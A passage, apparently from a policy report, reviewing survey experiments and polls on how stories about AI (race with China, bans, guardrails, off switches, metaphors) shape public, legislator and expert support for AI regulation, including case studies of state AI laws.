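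This kind of percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the score would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The change is about 4% of the scale's full length. The stories about risks to daily life and about AI's electricity use raised support for regulation by similar amounts.

The nationalist passage did not increase support for military investment. But everyone in the control group had already read about the arms race, so the experiment tested only the effect of a longer argument for winning it, not the effect of first hearing that there is one.

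Oddly, the same warning worked with Musk's quotation but not with Hawking's. Hawking's more hopeful ending might have cancelled the fear, much as Johanna's hope article did less than her fear article to raise support for a pause. People may also have reacted to the speaker, or the difference may be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons with the control group and found one significant result. A rough calculation from the published answers suggests that this result would probably not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

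The participants also didn't have to choose between racing and cooperating, and their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). The correlation was slightly stronger among people who read the war-risk passage, at −0.12 according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, but even they mostly did not treat the two policies as opposites.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers ran it four years before ChatGPT was released and before the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Musk now runs an AI company, and Engagious dropped his warnings from its script in 2026 after they failed to convince conservatives.

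### Newer evidence on the race

Recent experiments that present the race argument to randomly chosen people and then ask about AI rules are hard to find. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu study the related question of how rivalry between the United States and China affects which new technologies people prefer. Polls such as Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) measure how much people care about leading in AI, but not how the race argument affects their opinions.

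The 2018 result may no longer hold. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, reports that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps some people who find AI dangerous want their own army to have it. A survey can't establish that the fear caused the support, but campaigners should be careful about assuming that a frightening message will reduce support for military AI.

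The experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to testing policy choice. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules.

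One would expect this if people in the two leading AI powers think more about winning. But the two countries differ from the other five in many ways, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not give anyone the race argument. Another team could show half the participants a passage about a rival before they choose between proposals. That would test whether the argument makes people give up safety or international rules when they have to choose, which the 2018 experiment could not do.

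### From blame to regulation

A change in whom people blame is weak evidence of a change in the regulation they want. In the Dr. AI experiment, readers rated the company's blame at about 70 out of 100 in both versions, well above the AI's, so those who wanted the company to pay would probably have wanted that in either version. Readers also rated the AI and the company separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the company less.

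The same judgement about blame can also lead to different remedies. A reader who blames Dr. A.I. might want the government to ban it, or might decide that nobody could have prevented the harm. A reader who blames the company might want it to compensate the families but keep selling the product. So if the word "agent" did shift blame from the company to the machine, it might lower support for liability and raise support for a ban, but researchers would need to measure support for those policies, as well as blame, to find out.

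Courts don't have to follow the public's view of who acted. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about fares from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The best evidence that wording can affect a remedy comes from an experiment about a person, described by Petersen and Almor. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky told readers about a Mrs Smith, who set fire to a tablecloth while reaching for a napkin. Readers told that "she toppled the candle" blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, than those told that "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result. But Mrs Smith was the only person readers could hold liable, whereas an AI system has a maker, an owner and a user who might each be liable.

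Researchers could adapt that design by asking how much Health A.I. should pay the families, and whether medical chatbots should need government approval before release. Without such a test, campaigners who call AI a tool to build support for stricter liability are guessing that it works.

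## Surveys of the public: which proposals win, and against what alternative

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the stories, and participants did not have to choose between policies. Surveys can help with both limits, because some researchers ask people to describe AI in their own words and some pollsters make people pick between proposals.

### People's own metaphors

In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked about 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". They collected 11,790 usable answers, used software to group those with similar meanings into 50 clusters, and merged the clusters by hand into 20 main metaphors.

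The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, with about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant and a robot (8% each) and a computer (7%). Few people drew on old stories. Genies, wizards and fortune tellers made up 4% of the answers, gods 1%, and figures from folklore, such as fairy godmothers and the devil, another 1%. None of the 20 groups was about extinction, although the robot group included the Terminator, and about 2% of people compared AI to a plant or another living thing that might outgrow human control. This doesn't show that the apocalypse narrative is rare, because the researchers asked for a metaphor for "how AI works", which invites an answer about its mechanism, not its future.

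Over the period, metaphors comparing AI to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those comparing it to computers and search engines became less so. To measure how human-like the metaphors were, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a description of AI better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. On average, the metaphors also sounded 41% warmer but 8% less competent. By mid-2024, many Americans were already describing AI as something like a colleague, two years before Nadella suggested treating models as insiders.

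People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But the choice of metaphor explained little of the variation in trust. Age, sex, race, the date and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of it. The 20 metaphors added 3 percentage points, and ratings of how warm, competent and human each answer sounded added another 6. Even these additions mean less than they appear to, because calling AI "a wise old friend" comes close to saying that you trust it. Cheng and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so we can't tell from their data whether people who think of AI as a tool want different laws from people who think of it as a brain.

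*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), an older British survey, instead supplied the stories, giving 1,078 people four hopes about AI and four matching fears. The table shows the share who had heard each one. It also shows the shares who chose the top or bottom three points of a ten-point scale for how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
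|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope: computers make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Fear: machines replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Hope: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Fear: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Hope: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Fear: people prefer AI to each other | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
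| Hope: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Fear: we become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. A writer who promises smarter weapons or a perfect artificial friend may intend a progress narrative, but many readers would take it as a warning.

In a survey by Cave and colleagues, about 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said that nobody would consult them, and others that the technology would advance whatever anyone did. One wrote that it was "out of the bottle now". People who believe this have little reason to consider a pause, but Cave and colleagues did not ask about particular policies. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so the percentages are probably out of date.

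### A ban that wins and loses

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers policy in much more depth. On 10 and 11 June, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online and offered them three approaches to AI, two at a time.

- With no regulation, the makers of AI would face no extra rules, and only users would answer for illegal acts.
- With guardrails, companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models.
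- With a ban, nobody could build AI more powerful than today's until further research had proved that it would be safe.

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% |

The remaining voters were unsure. Support for the same ban was 63% in one question and 21% in another, a difference of 42 percentage points. By comparison, Battiston's pessimistic speech raised support for government intervention by 6.7 points.

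However, nobody needs to have changed their mind between the questions. A voter who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last will side with the majority every time. If all 1,007 people answered all three questions, at least 29% must have ranked the options in this order, because the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation and the 66% who preferred guardrails to a ban add up to 129%. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully claim that most voters agree with them, depending on which question they cite.

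A policy's plausibility therefore depends on the alternatives offered as well as the story told about AI. Most voters prefer a ban to leaving AI alone, although Andreessen's manifesto makes a ban look absurd. But a ban is a second choice, and it loses two thirds of its support when guardrails are also an option. This gives companies that fear a ban a reason to support moderate rules. A ban can still become important if Congress can't agree on guardrails, because the real decision may then be between a ban and nothing.

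In the full wording from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the guardrails would include "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". This wording assumes the control narrative's main claim, that engineers can keep powerful AI under control if the law requires it. MIRI would reply that nobody knows how to build such a guardrail for superintelligence. Voters who accept the wording have little reason to choose a ban, because the milder option already promises what the ban is meant to achieve. The 66% may therefore reflect confidence in control as much as dislike of bans.

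The option with no regulation lost both times. It resembles a strict tool narrative, in which only the user is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of that narrative includes incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so we can infer little about its appeal from these results.

Another result from the same survey shows how much the form of a question matters. The institute found that 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. In practice this would be a ban that lasts until somebody produces proof, like the one that only 21% chose over guardrails. It would start at a higher level of capability, but this question also asked voters only to agree or disagree, without offering a milder alternative.

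### Data centres and state laws

The institute repeated the exercise with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Given a choice between local data centres with no AI rules and no new data centres, 57% wanted none and 21% would allow them. When the data centres came with guardrails, support for keeping them out fell to 38%, and 47% would allow them. Republicans accepted regulated data centres by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly, at 44% each. The guardrails included retraining for workers as well as safety rules, so it isn't clear which of these raised support.

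The AI Policy Institute's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) called this "majority support", although 47% is not a majority. Regulated data centres did get 73% in a third question, but the only alternative was data centres with no AI rules. Respondents who wanted no data centre at all had no way to say so except by answering "not sure".

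Voters' answers about state laws can be accurately reported as support for either side, because the largest group holds a position that each side can partly claim. Half of voters said that states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would not let them regulate AI at all. The AI Policy Institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could add the first and third groups and report that 66% think states should give way to Congress sooner or later.

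### What an off switch would be

The most popular proposal in the survey was a "guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", which 86% of voters agreed with, including 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans.

It was also one of the easiest questions to answer. Voters did not read an argument against the switch, learn what it would cost or have to give anything up for it. The institute did not explain how the switch would work. It could mean control over specialised chips, a company's power to withdraw a model, or a way to cut the electricity to a data centre. MIRI's version, with its monitoring and legal powers, is more demanding still, and voters who pictured a simple off button have not endorsed it. The result shows that hardly anyone objects to the idea of stopping a dangerous machine. That helps a politician who wants to introduce a bill, but it is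 weak evidence about which bill would keep its support.

When the institute included arguments for and against, support was lower but still well ahead of opposition. Compulsory safety tests before release had 71% in favour and 13% against, a formal review of advanced models 65% and 19%, and government testing for national security risks 59% and 23%. These are different proposals, so the gap between 86% and 59% doesn't measure the effect of the counterarguments.

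In 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults and found that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering, so people can evidently accept part of the progress narrative and still support regulation.

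### How far to trust these numbers

The AI Policy Institute takes a side in this debate. Its press release from earlier in the year, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), includes a statement that voters "want lawmakers to act", and *The AI Safety Majority* is not a neutral title. The institute also drew its sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys. To its credit, it published every question in full, so readers can see that the off switch was presented with no competing proposal.

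Other pollsters also find majority support for regulating AI. In July 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems and 80% support for letting the federal government block a risky system. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered people three answers, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little. So the institute's wording did not create the demand for rules, but its exact percentages depend on the alternatives it offered.

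### How much Americans want to win the race

The race argument can look very popular or rather weak, depending on the question. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72% of about 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that only 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed considered American leadership extremely or very important.

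Another 34% told Pew that leadership was somewhat important, bringing the total to 77%, so the results do not show that enthusiasm had collapsed. In RAND's survey, about 45% of people gave a score of 9 or 10. Each survey therefore contains one figure near three quarters and another near two fifths, and the analyst chooses which to put in the headline.

In Pew's survey, the argument also appealed more to Republicans and older people. American leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or over but 26% of those under 30. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). Many Americans therefore see a race in which their country has to catch up, while politicians often warn about losing a lead.

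Neither survey made people choose between winning and something else they wanted, and nor did Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey that did. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping ahead of China, and a majority chose stricter rules. A year earlier, majorities in another of the firm's surveys had wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's development. Voters want both safety and a lead over China, but most would put safety first if they had to choose.

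A similar question produced a narrower result. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which risk was bigger. A plurality, 43%, were more worried about lightly regulated companies, while 33% were more worried about strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Voters were only comparing the two risks, so someone who feared China more could still think some rules are worth having.

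In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the race argument depended on the alternative. Asked about their main goal for AI policy, 71% of voters chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. But when the alternative was a government safety review, 69% wanted the review and 19% wanted to focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. Just before answering this second question, voters read that some leaders want to stay ahead of foreign competitors and that some officials fear unreviewed models could threaten national security.

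Many voters seem to accept the AI race as a reason to keep the technology from adversaries, but not as a reason to leave companies alone. The White House treats these as parts of one plan. Among voters, 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI with adversaries, but voters preferred more safety review to leaving companies alone.

### A choice between whole proposals

In forced choices like these, each pair of options differs in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference led people to choose one over the other. Lundgren and Tallberg avoided this problem in their seven-country study by using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers assemble proposals from randomly chosen parts and then work out how much each part contributed to people's choices.

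Each proposal had a purpose (safety or innovation), an author (governments or firms) and a level (national or international), so there were eight possible proposals. Each participant compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and war. The two proposals in a pair were never identical.

The main result for each part is its marginal mean, the share of proposals containing it that people chose:

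marginal mean for safety = safety proposals chosen ÷ safety proposals shown

A part of a proposal that makes no difference to people's choices scores 50%. Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap of 12 percentage points between safety and innovation, with scores of about 56% and 44%. These scores understate the preference because, on average, both proposals had the same purpose in three out of every seven pairs. People had to choose one whatever they thought of that purpose, so those pairs always average 50%. If x is the percentage who chose safety over innovation in the other pairs, then 3/7 × 50 + 4/7 × x = 56, and x is about 60. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only a quarter as strong, and by the same calculation the preferred option won about 53% of the time in each case.

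These margins are much smaller than the AI Policy Institute's 69% to 19%, possibly because both proposals here were forms of regulation, whereas the institute's voters were choosing between more review and no new review requirements. Participants in the conjoint experiment could not choose a ban or reject both proposals. Careless answers may also have narrowed the margins, since 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, although excluding them hardly changed the findings.

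Results varied around the averages from country to country. Safety's advantage was largest in Britain, Germany and the United States, but in China it was too small to be statistically clear. People in all four of these countries preferred governments to firms, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. People supported international rules in every country surveyed except China and the United States.

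Americans' lack of a clear preference on this point may reflect a partisan split rather than indifference. A Fox News (2026) poll in May found 51% of voters in favour of coordinating AI regulation with other countries and 49% in favour of acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted independence. The AI Policy Institute found more support for cooperation, with 55% for shared international safety standards and 26% against, even though it warned voters that China might carry on without restrictions. But the institute also compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and it let people say they were unsure, which 19% did.

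Lundgren and Tallberg also compare public preferences with what governments do. The European Union's approach is closest to what people want. The American approach, which emphasizes innovation, companies and national freedom of action, is the furthest away, including from what Americans want. Public support has therefore not been enough to get policies adopted in the United States. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, so a lack of urgency doesn't obviously explain the gap. But a question about AI alone can't show whether those voters would put it ahead of housing or health care. Officials may also hear more from specialists than from the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner,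 Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found that academic specialists see less risk and more benefit in AI than the public does.

### Which military uses people reject

In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people most wanted international rules for AI in war. The control narrative's simplest slogan is also about war, that a machine should never decide to kill. The nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* tests how far that belief extends. In January 2026, participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from studying satellite images of supply routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

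The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and people might have rated an attacking one lower. Respondents rated each use by itself, so the survey doesn't show whether they would rather have human soldiers do the same job.

People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of military AI overall. Their objection was associated with lower support only for lethal uses, especially the fully autonomous system. Overall support depended much more on how useful people thought AI was for society. A one-point increase in perceived usefulness was associated with a 0.45-point increase in support for military AI, compared with 0.17 points for a one-point more favourable view of military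 force. A strong moral belief about human control thus seems to turn people against one policy without reducing their support for related ones.

### Why these correlations are not causes

It is tempting to read such figures as proof that worldviews produce policy opinions. There are several other ways to get the same pattern.

People's opinions of AI may shape the metaphors they choose, rather than the reverse. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and likes it may call it a friend for that reason. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show which comes first. Participants also wrote their metaphor before they rated their trust, so anyone who had just called AI a thief might have felt obliged to give a low rating to be consistent.

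A third factor may cause both opinions. For example, party loyalty may lead a Republican voter both to care about beating China and to oppose international rules, and removing one opinion would not necessarily change the other.

Survey results can also reflect how people use rating scales. In the military survey, support was higher among people who saw more benefits in AI, but also among those who saw more risks and those with more confidence in the international order. The researchers suggest that a high risk score may simply mean that someone finds AI important. Part of the pattern could also come from people who tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

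Lundgren and Tallberg chose the parts of each proposal at random, so they can say that replacing "innovation" with "safety" caused more people to pick it. They also found that people who considered AI risky preferred safety more strongly, but this is only a correlation, because they did not randomly assign people's level of worry. Such correlations can mislead about cause. When Pauketat and colleagues made AI seem more harmful, support for bans did not clearly change.

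## Evidence on legislators, officials and experts

Most Americans want firmer rules for AI than their federal government has adopted, so the stories that reach legislators matter. Legislators are harder to study than the public because there are few of them and most ignore surveys. Researchers have therefore emailed them and counted clicks, questioned the few who would answer, and read their debate records. Others have questioned AI scientists and the staff of an AI company, who may advise legislators or testify to them.

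### Six emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, both political scientists at Purdue University, emailed the offices of all state legislators in the United States, about 7,300 people. One of the two researchers also wrote the study of who leads whom on Twitter. They worked with a non-partisan AI think tank and invited the legislators to a webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or basic background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics.

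One story, about growing competition between the United States and China, was a version of the race argument. Another, from the present-harm account, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff found that legislators engaged 28% more with emails containing expert information, and 34% more with emails containing stories, than with emails giving basic background. They conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Emails about ethics also did as well as those about competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

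These increases are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If 3% of offices had responded to the basic email, a 34% increase would raise that to only about 4%. The basic email was also a weak comparison because it linked to the think tank's website but offered nothing to read about AI. Part of the increase may come from giving busy people something relevant to click on. Comparing stories with expert information avoids this problem, and the gap between those two was small.

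The ethics result is evidence against one possible reading of the Twitter study, that legislators ignore messages about ethics. But state legislators may differ from members of Congress.

Stories may not work equally well on every subject. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes encouraging Penn State research on emails about substance use. But in four large randomised trials of emails about climate change, American policymakers clicked on a fact sheet more often after a plain message than after messages that used emotional language, striking numbers or social norms. Emotional language is not the same as a story, but these results give campaigners reason to test a more vivid email before assuming it will do better.

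### From a click to a vote

Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A legislator could read about Robert Williams out of curiosity and still vote to let the police use facial recognition. Some of the clicks may also have come from aides. The experiment covers only attention, one of the four measures of policy plausibility, and a click takes much less attention than a hearing or a bill.

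*Limits of Lobbying* describes a more demanding experiment, in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators in two states policy expertise on bills already moving through the legislature. The researchers then recorded whether those legislators cosponsored the bills or supported them on social media. The paper also discusses two earlier studies, neither of which found that expertise alone reliably changed legislators' behaviour. In one, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by lobbying the staff in the capitol building.

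Expert information can therefore raise clicks by 28% without necessarily winning votes, and the same may be true of stories. Researchers could easily combine the two designs by sending some legislators a story about an AI bill and others only the facts, then comparing how many in each group cosponsored it.

### What 129 legislators said

In December 2021, Schiff and Schiff also emailed legislators a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines these answers with a study of state laws to explain why AI policy was less partisan then than it later became.

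The survey asked legislators to choose between two short narratives. In one, AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks "will not be too difficult to address". In the other, those risks are a major concern and innovators need to take them more seriously. Most legislators chose the second (73% overall and 70% of Republicans). Most (65%) also said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

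The parties differed more over particular uses of AI and over how to regulate it, as the table shows.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
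| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so by a rough calculation, any gap of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. The gaps on police, weapons and formal regulation are well above that. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than colleagues who don't.

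Most legislators in both parties accepted the same story about AI's risks but drew different conclusions from it. Most Republicans wanted less formal oversight or left the matter to industry, while two thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as voices to listen to. A legislator's existing view of government seems to determine which remedies they think fit the story, so persuading a legislator that AI is risky may not be enough to win support for a particular policy.

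Support also fell as the questions became more specific. Although 96% supported the "careful management" of AI and 65% wanted to start regulating, only 45% would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain products. This was the second most popular kind of law, after privacy laws. Legislators, like voters who endorse an off switch, can agree with a general aim without committing to a bill.

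### Which arguments divided the parties

Jacobson and colleagues then examined how legislators argued and voted on state laws that regulated AI between 2019 and 2022. They found five such laws and studied four cases, leaving out one in Alabama because its records were hard to obtain. The Illinois case covers both a law and a later amendment.

| State and subject | What the law did | Main problem in the debate | Vote |
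|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, release before trial | Opened documents about risk-scoring tools to the public | Transparency, after supporters moved away from bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, job interviews | Required notice and consent before AI analysed videos | Privacy and transparency | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, hiring | Made some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | Racial bias | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
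| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Made insurers test and report on their own systems | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Paused new purchases by police and public schools | Several, including racial discrimination | Republicans split |

Arguments about racial bias divided the parties most clearly. Legislators already disagreed about how much racism there was in hiring, insurance and policing and what the state should do about it, so when a bill's sponsor said that AI made racial bias worse, they took their usual sides. Transparency and privacy had no such history, and Republicans could support them without conceding anything in the older argument about racism.

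In Idaho, the sponsor changed his argument while the bill was under consideration. Courts were using software to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial, and the bill's supporters first warned that the software could introduce racial bias. One opponent, Representative Hartgen, denied that such bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers, who also opposed the bill, said that the existing bail system was unfair to people without money and that bias in algorithms was only "a theoretical potential problem".

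The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, responded by emphasising the software's secrecy. He said nobody could tell how much weight it gave to each factor, so legislators needed "to see inside the black box". He also asked what the country would be like in 2054 if people kept growing used to intrusive technology. He may have been thinking of the film *Minority Report*, in which police in that year arrest people for murders they haven't yet committed. If so, this is a rare example of the myth layer in a legislative debate.

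Chaney's bill barely got out of committee, but the legislature eventually passed it unanimously. The frame may explain this shift in support, but the bill also changed. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias and kept the public's right to inspect them. Some may have voted for the final version because it required less, whatever they thought of black boxes.

Companies that insure bail also had a financial interest in the bill, because they lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and risk-scoring software was part of the movement to do that. Jeff Clayton, who ran the companies' trade association, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. He told legislators to leave the problem of racial bias to academics if necessary, but to insist on transparency. The black-box story may have won votes, but the bail industry had reasons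 to want the bill before anyone told that story.

### The law that asked for more

Legislators often accept mild measures because each side can interpret them differently. When Illinois required employers to tell applicants about their use of AI, a Democrat could see the rule as a first step, while a Republican could see it as all that was needed. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, later warned that notice alone might not prevent discrimination and could give employers a justification for using AI. Jacobson and colleagues call such agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus" because it may end when someone proposes a stricter rule.

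The two Colorado laws don't fit this pattern, because a pause on one use of AI divided the parties less than a reporting requirement for insurance did. The insurance law required companies to test their own systems and had no enforcement, yet Republicans united against it. The facial recognition law stopped police and public schools from buying new systems until the state had worked out rules, and some Republicans voted for it.

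The witnesses may explain much of the difference. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the insurance bill or asked for radical changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups were on the other side, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two industry witnesses opposed it, while a police chiefs' association encouraged a pause. Insurers were an established local industry that would have to follow the new rules, while the facial recognition companies lacked consistent support from the police who used their products.

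Sponsors can also choose which area of policy to connect with AI, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Each area, such as education or criminal justice, has its own lobbyists, usual remedies and party quarrels. Colorado's bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators did not treat it purely as a crime bill. In Idaho, a civil liberties witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the issue to government power in general. The choice of policy area also affects who testifies.

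With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the argument from the effects of the industry, the type of rule and the witnesses. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they can't show which arguments kept other bills from passing. They acknowledge this limit, and a larger study of votes helps somewhat. In the Niskanen Center interview *Making AI policy*, political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes how he and his co-authors identified 181 state bills on AI and examined legislators' recorded votes on them. Jacobson and colleagues cite this research as evidence that legislators divide by party on consumer protection and that individual legislators' party and ideology increasingly matter. But votes alone don't show which story, if any, a legislator found convincing.

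All of this evidence predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The laws concerned tools that police, employers, courts and insurers use, so legislators had no reason to discuss extinction or superintelligence. Since then, the parties have moved further apart, and Jacobson and colleagues quote Vice President Vance telling a 2025 summit in Paris, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." The emails and the survey also went only to state legislators, not to members of Congress or the officials who write detailed rules. The evidence doesn't show whether the apocalypse narrative would divide the parties, as racial bias did, or unite some of them, as the black box did.

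### Experts, voters and the pace of development

Experts can influence legislators of both parties. In the 2021 survey, Democrats and Republicans were about equally willing to consult academics on AI's ethical implications and on security and competitiveness. If experts hold different narratives from the public, legislators may hear different proposals from the two groups.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 120 AI researchers and about 400 registered American voters in October 2023. For each of 18 risks, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause it in the next decade or two and how large the impact would be. The risks included lost privacy, discrimination, terrorist attacks, war between the United States and China, and human extinction.

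Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, but the two groups ranked the main kinds of risk similarly. Both thought that existential outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be worse if they happened. Most people seem able to care about both present harms and extinction, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest. This doesn't fit the idea that the two concerns belong to separate camps.

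The survey then asked people to choose between speeding AI up, keeping the current pace, slowing it down and pausing it indefinitely. Voters were more likely than experts to want to slow down, and less likely to want the same pace or a faster one. So the two groups agreed on which risks were worst but disagreed about how fast to proceed. Their different estimates of the overall danger may explain the disagreement, or experts may have more to lose from a slowdown, since AI research is their job. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether experts are complacent or voters are alarmist.

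The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. The researchers invited 8,000 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences around the world, and 1.5% took part. Those who finished had an average age of 32, and 84% were men. The voters were all American, averaged 44 and were almost evenly split between men and women. In separate 2024 surveys, Pew Research Center (2025) found that male experts were more optimistic about AI than female experts, so part of the gap between researchers and voters may come from the high share of men among the researchers.

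More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. These answers don't necessarily show strong support for a treaty, because the question combined treaties with charities and campaign groups in one option, and respondents had to choose between that option, companies and national governments. Lundgren and Tallberg's later experiment avoided this problem and found no such preference among Americans.

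Experts can be optimistic about AI without opposing regulation. Pew Research Center found that experts expected far more good from AI than the public did, including for jobs, but that both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax.

### The stories experts thought were missing

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, social science, literature and education for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The interviewees described positive stories in which AI solves the world's problems or works like magic, and negative ones in which it overtakes humanity or threatens people's jobs and safety. All of them thought this polarisation was unhelpful, and most blamed it on the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies.

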